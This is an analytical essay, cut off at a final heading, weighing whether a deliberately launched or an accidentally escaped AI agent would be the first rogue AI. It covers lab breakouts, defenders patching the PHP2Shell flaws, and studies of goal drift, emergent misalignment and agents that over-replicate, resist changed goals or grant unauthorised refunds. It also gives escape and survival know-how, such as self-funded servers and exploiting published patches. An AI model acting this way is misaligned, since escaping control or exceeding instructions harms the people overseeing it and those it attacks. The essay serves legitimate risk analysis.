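Mitchell is right that agents ordered to attack computers in a test will do so more often than agents in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent that writes software or answers email would escape, but a good guide to deliberately launched agents, because a launcher could well tell his agent to hack and connect it to the internet. Her objection weakens the case that accidents are imminent, but not the concern about deliberate launch.

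It doesn't cover everything, though. According to AndreyEx, nobody told the Trajectory Labs agents to attack a website or impersonate anybody. They had an impossible task and an order not to give up. That order was careless, but ordinary users give orders like it. In some of AISI's runs, the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by mistake, and AISI connected its agents deliberately. He said that in all these cases nobody was watching the agents properly. On this reading, only the OpenAI case shows agents defeating containment, and better monitoring would catch most of the rest.

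These distinctions help in guessing at μ. Suppose that breakouts as serious as July's happen twice a year, and that once models are past the survival threshold, one in ten breakouts ends with an agent that nobody can stop. Then μ is about 0.017 a month, and with a four-month lag and one launch a month, a launch comes first about 92% of the time. If half of the breakouts end that way, μ is 0.083 and a launch comes first about 66% of the time. Both fractions are guesses. According to Wiblin's summary of METR's May 2026 study of four leading AI companies, the companies' agents could start small unauthorised operations but could not keep them going for long. The study predates July, but it suggests that the fraction of breakouts ending with an unstoppable agent was still low in 2026.

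IBTimes UK quotes a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as warning that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same kind of misaligned behaviour could take over the internet "with a persistent botnet". On that timeline, such an accident would become possible between March and September 2027. The essay argued for slower AI development, but Amodei is better placed than most people to know what the next models can do.

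The July incident also happened during the access lag. IM1 was an unreleased prototype, so no one outside OpenAI could have launched it, and by the time outsiders can get an equally capable model, OpenAI will probably have newer prototypes that it could lose control of. The closest thing to a rogue AI in 2026 came from a laboratory by accident, and there is no public record of a comparable deliberate launch.

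### A scenario that expected a wave

Ånestrand's scenario, from May 2025, made the opposite prediction and gave dates. The first AI able to copy itself through the cloud without human help appears in early 2026. About six months later, a developer releases a sufficiently capable model openly. Some people run it with poor safeguards, while others deliberately send agents out, usually with some cryptocurrency to start them off. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue agents:

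- 70% earn money
- 20% fight cyberwars for governments
- 7% have miscellaneous goals, such as helping people or spreading a message
- 3% try to cause destruction

His forecast about the models was roughly right. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, made working copies of an open-weight model in 81% of Palisade's cooperative runs, though only on easy targets. GLM-5.2 followed in June, and AISI judged it about as good as Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks. The four-month lag is close to the six months he predicted a year ahead.

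The wave itself didn't arrive. A single quiet agent on a rented server could escape notice, but 100,000 could not, especially if a fifth of them were attacking other countries and many of the rest were stealing. Renting one processor for each agent would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day at the prices in Air and colleagues. Agents can share processors, but a large model needs several. The scenario assumes the agents could earn or steal that much. The agents of Spore.fun mostly failed to pay for themselves, and nobody has shown a large population doing so.

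Ånestrand was also right that people would use agents to make money. Criminals did so in 2026, but they kept command of their agents. In his scenario, most of the money-making agents pay the humans who deployed them, and many still follow those humans' instructions, yet he counts them as rogue because they operate beyond anyone's control. An owner whose agent still obeys him can presumably order it to stop. Some of the 100,000 agents would therefore be cases of misuse rather than deliberate launches, and the number of rogue agents in his scenario might be much smaller.

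The scenario includes both routes from the start, because one open release makes the model available to careless users and to people willing to launch a rogue agent on purpose. Even if the wave had come on schedule, it might have been hard to tell which kind of person had started its first agent.

### Whether any agent was still at large

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a rogue agent that was still running beyond anyone's control. In October, three months after the Hugging Face attack, Sourbut still called full escape hypothetical, and Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously*, wrote that fully independent replication "remains unproven".

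In November, technical failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK reports that the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. Neither officials nor the companies found any link to malicious AI. Investigators blamed a router installation for the aviation failure, JPMorgan reported a software bug, and Microsoft traced its outage to network capacity.

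The absence of confirmed cases is evidence about the launch rate if models were already past the survival threshold. Suppose that open-weight models crossed it with GLM-5.3 in August. At one launch a month, the chance of seeing none by early December would be about 3%. At one every ten months, it would be about 70%. So probably either open models weren't yet good enough, launches are much rarer than one a month, or somebody launched an agent and no one noticed.

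The same reasoning puts a weaker limit on the accident rate. If closed models crossed the threshold with Opus 4.6 in February, ten months without a lasting escape would be about 5% likely with μ at 0.3 and 61% likely with μ at 0.05, which is evidence for the lower rate. But escaping from a laboratory takes more capability than surviving outside one. If closed models couldn't yet escape, the ten months are almost no evidence of how often they will once they can.

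## The defenders' head start

Somebody could launch a rogue agent before any laboratory lost control of one, and the agent might still do little damage. By the time launchers can get a given model, defenders such as companies, governments and security firms will usually have had something as strong for months. This head start lets them find and repair the weaknesses that the agent would exploit, and later they can use stronger models to track it down. An agent that could cause a catastrophe in an unprepared world might fail against these defenses, so the head start raises the danger threshold even though it doesn't make a launch less likely.

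### The step missing from Bengio's argument

In 2023 a reader of Bengio's essay objected in an online discussion that it left out the stage when humanity has superhuman, or nearly superhuman, AIs on its side. A rogue AI would have to be catastrophic for that humanity, the reader wrote, and not just for the humanity of 2023. This was the most common objection among the sceptics the reader had talked to who thought human-level AI was possible.

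The reader suggested four ways to repair the argument:

- Alignment may be so hard that nobody can trust a superhuman AI to fight a rogue one.
- It may be easier to build AIs that destroy the world than AIs that prevent its destruction.
- The world itself may be much easier to destroy than to protect.
- Careful people may hold back from building powerful AI while reckless people go ahead.

If alignment is that hard, Bengio's conclusion follows, but we would also have reason to fear every powerful AI, as the reader noted. Accidental misalignment would also be more likely to produce dangerous rogue AI first, since the laboratories' own models would probably be misaligned.

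The reader illustrated the fragile world with a toy example. Suppose that AIs with a collective IQ of 200 can destroy the world, but preventing this takes AIs with a collective IQ of 300. Whether the gap is fatal depends on how fast AI improves. If the best models gain 50 points a year and launchers are seven months behind, launchers reach 200 seven months after the leaders do. The leaders need two years to get from 200 to 300, so the world has no defence for 17 months. If the best models gain 200 points a year, the leaders reach 300 in six months, a month before launchers reach 200. A lag of the same number of months is a bigger gap in ability when progress is fast. (The example ignores the time it takes to build and install defences, which faster models might not shorten much.)

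The fourth repair requires only that careful people believe alignment is hard, whether or not it is. If the leading laboratories agreed not to go beyond some level of capability until their alignment methods had caught up, and one group ignored the agreement, that group would eventually have the strongest AI.

Another participant gave two answers to the objection. First, once AIs can improve AI, capability might grow so quickly that the rogue AI faces a world hardly better prepared than it was in 2023. Second, a defending AI has to be safe, which limits what it can do, so it might not stay ahead of a rogue AI that has no such limits. The second answer is persuasive when both sides have equally good models, but weaker against someone who releases a model that is months out of date.

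Bengio covered the missing step later that year in his FAQ, where he proposed a poll on four statements. One is that people could protect themselves with existing defensive measures even after somebody had given a superhuman AI a catastrophic goal. He multiplies the rest of the risk by the chance that this is false, so if defence would succeed nine times in ten, the risk falls tenfold. But the statement covers only existing measures, so it excludes whatever defenders build during their head start.

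### Why defenders would be ahead

Defenders may have a head start because falling training costs also benefit the biggest spenders. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two results of this trend. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and anyone with a fixed budget can afford better performance than before (the performance effect). The companies that spend most therefore tend to reach each new ability first, including dangerous ones, and stay ahead as older abilities spread. They could use that lead to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

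Pilz and colleagues also describe ways the lead could fail to help. On tasks where better models hardly improve performance, smaller developers catch up, although the leaders can still run many more copies. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability until the public already has the model. The lead would also narrow if frontier developers put safety ahead of capability, so careful developers could lose ground to reckless ones. And some defensive systems would need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval. An agent with that much freedom inside a power company's network could plausibly go rogue through accidental misalignment.

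The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She argues against trying to keep dangerous abilities from bad actors indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing a given ability falls so fast that enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive while achieving less and less. She would rather use the buffer to prepare, largely through measures that need not involve AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery from large cyberattacks, stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued for the same kind of effort, which reduces the harm from an ability that has already spread.

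Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can wait longer before releasing weights, or researchers can forecast a dangerous ability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it. She supports the modest delays that already exist.

Toner says her argument is about misuse, not loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines smarter than themselves. Deliberate release involves both problems, because a bad actor uses a dangerous tool and leaves behind an AI that nobody controls. Her reasoning seems to apply only as long as the agent is weaker than the systems defenders use.

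The head start also does more to limit the harm a rogue AI can do than to keep it from surviving, since fixing software flaws won't stop an agent that quietly pays for its own server.

### A world that no head start can protect

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the opposing case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

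Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out. Banning the materials would have been nearly hopeless. He thinks that many cities would have been destroyed, since a large enough population will include somebody who wants to do almost any given thing. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

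His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states get much better at stopping individuals before they act or at cooperating with each other, or people's motives become less varied. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

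According to Bostrom, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers the destructive method and closes when protection becomes affordable. In the toy example with IQs, the vulnerability opens at 200 and closes at 300. If no protection is possible, the vulnerability never closes, and a longer head start would not help the defenders.

A head start helps only against harms that defenders can learn to block. Hacking looks favourable to defenders because a software repair costs almost nothing to copy. Biology looks worse for them. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one, and a cure would still have to reach patients.

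But a rogue AI adds less danger in a more vulnerable world. If months-old models made it easy for anyone to start a devastating pandemic, a murderer could do it with an agent he still controlled, and ordinary misuse would probably cause the catastrophe before a deliberately released AI did.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose that a new model makes a new kind of attack possible, and that every computer of some type is exposed to it on the day the frontier reaches that ability. If defenders halve the number of exposed machines every two months, the share still exposed after *t* months is

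(1/2)^(*t*/2)

If launchers arrive after four months, 25% of the machines are still exposed. After seven months, about 9% are.

How much this hinders an agent that copies itself depends on how fast it would otherwise spread. Figures from Palisade's experiments implied that each copy would make about 14 more in a world full of vulnerable machines. If only a share *x* of its targets are still exposed, it makes about 14*x*, and the population shrinks once *x* falls below one in 14, or about 7%. A four-month lag leaves 3.5 new copies for each old one, which is still explosive. A seven-month lag leaves about 1.2, so the agent barely spreads, and an eight-month lag would stop it. (This assumes that the agent chooses targets blindly. If it can cheaply check which machines are exposed before attacking, repairs slow it much less.)

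This result depends mostly on the assumption of steady repair. If instead the owners of 70% of the machines halve their exposure every two months and nobody ever repairs the other 30%, then 48% are still exposed after four months and 36% after seven. However long the lag, the exposed share never falls below 30%, and each copy makes at least four more.

### Finding the PHP flaws first

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, provided the best test of a head start in 2026. In October its maintainers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

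People had known about the weakness for a while. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the maintainers, a team of one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, saw no immediate cause for concern and debated how to fix it without breaking other software. They might have been right that it wasn't urgent if all the potential attackers had been human. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED, quotes a researcher at the security company Wiz as saying that an attacker couldn't have used the bug, "at least, not a human one".

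In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, working under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, used frontier models and their own expertise to turn the weakness into working exploits. OpenAI and Wiz later found the flaws independently. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, OpenAI then spent two months coordinating a response with the maintainers, security companies and governments. It also committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity tools, for organisations that provide essential services but have little money for security.

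The early work gave some defenders an advantage. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Linux distributors received the fix before the public. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had protective rules running about nine hours before the announcement on 21 October.

But the flaw didn't stay secret. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that somebody tried to exploit it against one of Amazon's decoy servers on 17 October. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of it. A leak is the obvious explanation, and ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* quotes a security adviser who said it gave attackers a "huge head start". Independent discovery is also possible. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, an article about the hosting company Webglobe, cites the Cloud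 Security Alliance as saying that three teams found the flaws within about five weeks. If three friendly teams could do that, a hostile team renting similar models could too.

The attacks did less damage than many experts feared. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), summarising an account by the security company Kaspersky, dates the first confirmed successful attack, on a decoy server, to 24 October. Investigators later found that attackers had located about 19,000 devices, picked 240 as targets, and broken into 25 firewalls and management servers, three of them apparently linked to the US government. The exploit depended on details of each server's setup, so nobody had a version that worked everywhere. Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but many may have been harmless. Webglobe's technical chief told Lupa.cz that the thousands of requests it saw were mostly scans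 by tools that check whether a server is vulnerable.

The defenders therefore fixed the flaws first because they had found them first, but the repair came out only three days before the first confirmed break-in. An attacker had probably tried to break in four days before the repair.

### Publishing a repair and installing it

Most of the exposure came after a repair was available. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed 87,865 websites that did not show a repaired version of PHP on 22 October. On networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96% showed the repair two days after its release, and nearly the same share did after two weeks. On cloud servers, where each owner installs updates, 13% showed it after two days and 23% after two weeks. Some owners may have installed a repair that IPinfo couldn't detect because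 it didn't change the version number. Most of the cloud sites that stayed vulnerable were already out of date before the flaw became known.

Counts of the whole internet show a similar pattern. According to @IT, the security company Censys first counted about 46 million vulnerable servers, then 29 million two weeks later, or 63% of the original number. If repair had continued at the same proportional rate, about 40% would have remained vulnerable after four weeks. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported on 19 November that more than half remained vulnerable.

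Even these counts may overstate how many owners made repairs. Heute's *Tausende Websites in Österreich mit großen PHP-Lücken* describes a survey by the consultancy EY and risikomonitor.com that found 46,182 vulnerable websites in Austria. When the researchers checked again, 28,622 were still vulnerable, but only 6,322 had been updated. They could not recheck the other 11,000 or so, some of which may have gone offline or started hiding their version number. Of the sites they could recheck, 18% had been updated, compared with 6% in Germany. Across Europe, 81% of the remaining vulnerable servers ran versions of PHP that no longer receive regular security updates, and on average those versions had gone 4.7 years without one.

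Unrepaired machines are also worse off than before anyone found the flaw. IPinfo explains that attackers can work out what was wrong by comparing the old code with the new, which Google's analysts had caught an AI system doing automatically. TechRadar reports that attackers hit hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in the PaperCut print server became public in August. So a launcher's agent doesn't need to be able to find a flaw, only to understand the repair, which is much easier. When defenders use frontier models to find flaws, they protect everyone who installs the repairs but make it easier to attack those who don't. A repair also won't remove an agent that has already got into a server.

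Repairs can also be incomplete. On 19 November PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, which *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) connects to an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. One of them, phpAfterShell, bypassed the October repair, so Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* advised everyone who had updated in October to update again. The security firm Depthfirst had found it with AI models tuned for security work, and Root.cz knew of no attacks that used it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026), exploiting the new flaws required unusual configurations. Defenders had again found the flaw first, but they had to persuade the same owners to update a second time.

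The owners have more and more to do. IPinfo reports that the main US database received more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November, about four times the average for 2025. TechRadar adds that defenders spent time checking hundreds of supposed PHP exploits, probably written by AI, that didn't work. The flood may pass. Jake Williams, of the security firm Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If frontier models find every flaw that an older model could find, someone who releases the older model will have only neglected machines to attack. But programmers keep writing new code, some of it with new flaws.

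The PHP case also shows that preparing a repair uses up part of the head start. About two and a half months passed between Calif's exploits and the release of the repair, during which ordinary owners had nothing to install. The table shows how much this delay changes the worked example, and includes the case in which 30% of the machines are never repaired.

| Lag before launchers arrive | Steady repair from day one | Repair starts after 2.5 months | 30% never repaired | Late start and 30% never repaired |
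|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% still exposed | 59% | 48% | 72% |
| 7 months | 9% | 21% | 36% | 45% |
| 12 months | 2% | 4% | 31% | 33% |

Preparing repairs faster would help a great deal if the lag were four months, but would hardly matter if it were twelve, because by then almost everything still exposed would belong to people who never install repairs. Delaying the release of open weights therefore helps only up to a point. After that, the remaining gains come from moving old servers to hosts that update them automatically, or taking them offline. The 30% is a guess and, judging by the PHP figures, may be too low for some kinds of software.

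### An escape from the frontier

The defenders' head start depends on how old the agent's model is, not on anyone's motives. An agent that escaped from a laboratory by accident would probably run on one of the newest models, so defenders elsewhere would have no head start. If the company had not yet released the model, they might even be behind, because no one would have repaired the flaws that only this model could find. Hugging Face was in roughly this position in July, when the agents that attacked it were running mainly on a prototype that OpenAI had not released.

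The company could use the same model to hunt the escaped agent, and it would probably have far more processors than the agent. But Pilz and colleagues note that if advanced models are hard to control, they are also hard to use for defence. If a fault in training made the agent escape, the copies hunting it would have had the same training.

An insider or a thief with the newest weights could also release a model before defenders had prepared for it, but most people who deliberately released an AI would be using a model that defenders had been preparing for, however badly, for months. So someone could well release the first rogue AI deliberately, while the first dangerous one escapes from a laboratory by accident.

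In the FAQ, Bengio worries most that someone might find a better algorithm which, with the data and computing power that leading companies already use, suddenly produces an AI far more intelligent than any other. He accepts that a large and varied set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence would help to counter a rogue one, but none would exist just after such a jump. He thinks the people in charge of the new system would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and that a committee, not one person, should decide what to ask of it in the first tests. He thinks society has a chance to adapt if AI improves slowly enough.

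A jump in capability could help defenders if the developers kept control of the new system and used it for repairs, since their lead over launchers would be larger than ever. If the system escaped or an insider launched it, nobody else would have one to match it.

Toner also raises the possibility that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The Toronto researchers did something like this on a small scale when they gave a mediocre model better software. If that happened, a launcher who already had the weights would not have to wait out any lag, and defenders would have only as long as he took to learn the technique.

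## Agents that drift from their launchers' goals

According to the argument that a deliberate launch comes first, only the accidental route has to wait for misalignment. That is right if the launcher only wants an agent that no one can stop. But most launchers would also want it to do something, such as earn money or kill people, and they couldn't correct it after release. The agent might keep to its mission for as long as it runs, break down, or drift into something harmless. It might also start doing something that its launcher never wanted and can no longer prevent.

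An agent must be very well aligned with its launcher to keep to its mission. Ordinary users can correct an agent when they notice it has misunderstood them. A launcher has to get the instructions right before release, and the agent must then apply them for months to situations the launcher didn't foresee. If nobody knows how to make an agent do this reliably, unsolved alignment hampers malicious launchers too.

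How much drift hampers launchers depends on what they want. It doesn't hamper someone who frees an AI on principle or to see what happens. Someone who wants mass death needs the agent to stick to a difficult plan, although they may not mind if it causes a different disaster instead. Someone who wants an income needs the agent to keep paying them.

### How well agents hold on to a goal

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then traded for 30 simulated quarters while emails and news articles pushed it towards the opposite goal without ordering it to change. The drift score, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift), measured how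 much less of its budget the agent put into shares that suited its goal than it did without this pressure.

All four models drifted. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given one to cut emissions. Drift under this kind of pressure nearly disappeared when the researchers added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", which a launcher could easily do too.

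Agents had a harder time when they had to pursue one goal as a means and then return to another. In a second set of runs, the researchers told them to make profits until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost entirely to its original goal after 64. The researchers meant this as an early test for "intrinsification", in which an AI adopts a means, such as money or power, as a permanent goal. A launched agent would face that risk constantly, because it would have to earn money and keep itself running before it could do anything else.

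Imitation seemed to cause more of the drift than forgetting did. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, the agents drifted much less. When they filled the agents' past replies with nonsense, the agents drifted more. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

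*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. In a simulated hospital queue, most of the models recovered. A launched agent that upgrades itself by downloading better models could inherit drift in the same way, because each new model would start from the notes of a worse one.

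Menon and colleagues also changed the agent's instructions halfway through some runs. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal. Holding on to a goal can therefore be a problem, and the researchers warn that drift-resistant agents could be more dangerous because they might resist correction and sustain a deception for longer.

Agents also drift more readily toward some values than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a standing rule that put one value above another, such as speed above security, then planted comments in the code that argued for the opposite. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run when it favoured speed, but it mostly complied when the rule favoured security. Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly gave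 way to arguments for privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy for usefulness.

Such values would work against a launcher with a harmful mission. An agent launched to defraud pensioners would receive messages from its victims, and a model with strong safety training might come to act on them. A launcher can try to remove those values first, but doing so has drawbacks.

All these experiments gave agents a choice between two goals in a short simulation. A launched agent would face messier choices for months, among people with strong reasons to talk it out of its mission, so it could drift much more than the newer models' results suggest.

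### Forgotten limits and breakdowns

A long-running agent can't keep its whole history in view, so the software around it regularly replaces older parts with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents built on seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, let the software summarise the history, and then asked for the forbidden action. No agent broke a rule that it could still see. After one round of summarising, they broke the rules 30% of the time.

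Agents broke rules because the summary had left them out. In a check on five of the models, agents broke 38% of the rules missing from the summary and none of those the summary kept. Summarising raised violations most for rules particular to one organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database.

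The limits a launcher might set, such as "stop at a thousand copies" or "stay out of this country", are arbitrary rules of the same sort. If the summary keeps the task but drops the limits, the agent will continue the task without them. A launcher who knows about the problem can avoid most of it by putting the limits in the permanent instructions, which the software never summarises. Rules placed there did not decay at all in Chen's tests.

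Other agents stop making sense. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a "meltdown" loop in some runs and rarely recovered. The breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the agent's memory filling up.

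The risk of permanent breakdown should discourage anyone who wants to launch a single agent. An agent with a 5% chance each month of breaking down for good would have about a 54% chance of lasting a year. Copying makes breakdowns much less of a problem, because a population can keep growing if each copy makes more than one successor before it fails.

### The side effects of removing refusals

A launcher with a harmful mission needs a model that won't refuse it. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study of models trained to obey users whatever they ask, found that some still refused certain requests, and most were hard to steer, flattered their users and lacked a coherent character. Some also showed emergent misalignment, which means that training on a narrow task had made them misaligned in general. Extra training reduced these problems, so a skilled launcher might avoid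 them, but a careless one probably wouldn't.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports the same effect after narrow training in medicine, finance or sport, with misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts. OpenAI also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for wrong information or vulnerable code.

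A small amount of bad training data may be enough to make a model dishonest. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) mixed faulty medical answers into ordinary training data. Even when the faulty answers made up 1% of the mixture, dishonesty rose by roughly 30 percentage points in one of the four models and 24 in another.

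So a criminal who trains a model for one kind of fraud might release an agent that is malicious about everything. But most of these experiments measured answers to questions, and an agent that gives malicious answers a quarter of the time doesn't necessarily have a harmful plan. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

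An experiment that did involve actions found narrower effects. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained an open-weight Llama model on artificial records of agents using tools. In a test that tempted the model to leak information, its leak rate rose from 4.6% to about 24%, and removing the harmful actions from the records made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the misalignment would appear only in specific settings.

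Critics also question what the question-and-answer tests measure. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a model trained on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences that gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, close to the 4% another group found after training on deliberately bad code. Some of what looks like learned malice may therefore be a general result of odd training. If so, even innocent changes by a launcher could disturb the model's behaviour.

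The damage is sometimes easy to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on a small number of correct answers, even on a different subject, suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) that training on beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the training situations, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. If open-weight developers adopted such methods, launchers would have more to undo, although someone who can retrain a model can change it more effectively than someone using hostile prompts.

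### Agents that change as they work

An agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same, because it learns from the notes and tools it accumulates. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called harmful changes of this kind "misevolution" and found them even in agents built on leading models.

Liu and colleagues tested 11 models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each agent received a record of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. An AI judge decided whether the response was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses without and with the record for five of the models.

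| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| GLM-4.7 (open-weight) | 80 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 40 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The agents repeated whatever had earned good feedback before, such as giving refunds that nobody had authorised. The samples were small, about ten cases per field, and the researchers wrote the records to contain tempting shortcuts. Still, ten of the 11 models took the shortcuts, and safety reminders helped only sometimes. A launched agent gets its feedback from the world, mostly as money received and servers lost, and nobody checks whether it is learning the right lesson.

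Tools also caused problems. When agents made a tool and later reused it on a new, more sensitive task, the result was unsafe in 24% to 56% of trials, depending on the model. When they looked for code online, they adopted projects containing planted malicious code in 82% to 95% of trials. An agent that does this might not stay beyond everyone's control for long, since whoever planted the code could take it over from the launcher.

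Drift can make agents harder to trick. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the file containing their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one rewritten file to four models and tried to trick them with hidden instructions on web pages. All four fell for fewer tricks than before, and the weakest model's rate dropped from 53% to 33%. The researchers think people had steered the forum towards security, the subject of many popular posts. Agents whose original file stressed security mostly left it unchanged, so a launcher's first wording may limit how far later versions stray.

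### Which agents become numerous

Even if no individual agent changed its goal, the population could still move away from what launchers wanted. Dan Hendrycks made the general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals differ, copies resemble their originals, and some kinds leave more copies than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet these conditions as companies and armies compete, and thinks selfish traits, such as deceiving people and seeking power, would spread as a result.

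Natural selection could act on launched agents without any mutation, because different launchers would give different orders. Suppose one launcher's agents spend all their spare income on new copies and double each month, while another's spend half of it on copies and grow by 50% a month. If both launchers start with the same number, the first launcher's agents will make up 97% of the total after a year. Agents that put their own survival and copying first would become the most numerous even if only a few launchers wanted agents with those priorities.

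Launchers might also encourage this by telling agents to keep running. Liu and colleagues told agents to keep a service available while an automated process kept shutting parts of it down. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies without drifting from that goal. It expanded beyond three instances in 90% of runs but managed the proper solution, a separate new deployment, in only 40%.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that the three conditions aren't enough to produce selfishness. Dogs and cattle vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders choose which ones reproduce, and they choose docile animals. People likewise decide which AI systems to copy, so even ruthless competition between companies might favour obedient ones. The more closely people direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild.

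This is a good reply about commercial AI, where a customer can cancel a system that doesn't serve him. It doesn't help with launched agents, because nobody is left to breed them. Boudry and Friederich accept this, and agree that AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger.

Selection among launched agents would still need a growing population and enough time. Spore.fun had all three conditions, yet only its original agent survived. Computers copy files exactly, so new variation within a family of agents would have to come from rewritten notes, retraining or a change of model. A launcher could slow these changes by having each copy check its instructions against the original.

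Defenders would also influence which agents survive. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments go after the most harmful agents first. That would favour agents that earn money quietly and do little damage over agents with a destructive mission. While agents are weak, selection might therefore make the population safer. But it would also favour agents that are hard to find and remove, which could be a serious danger once they became more capable.

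### An agent that sends its earnings home

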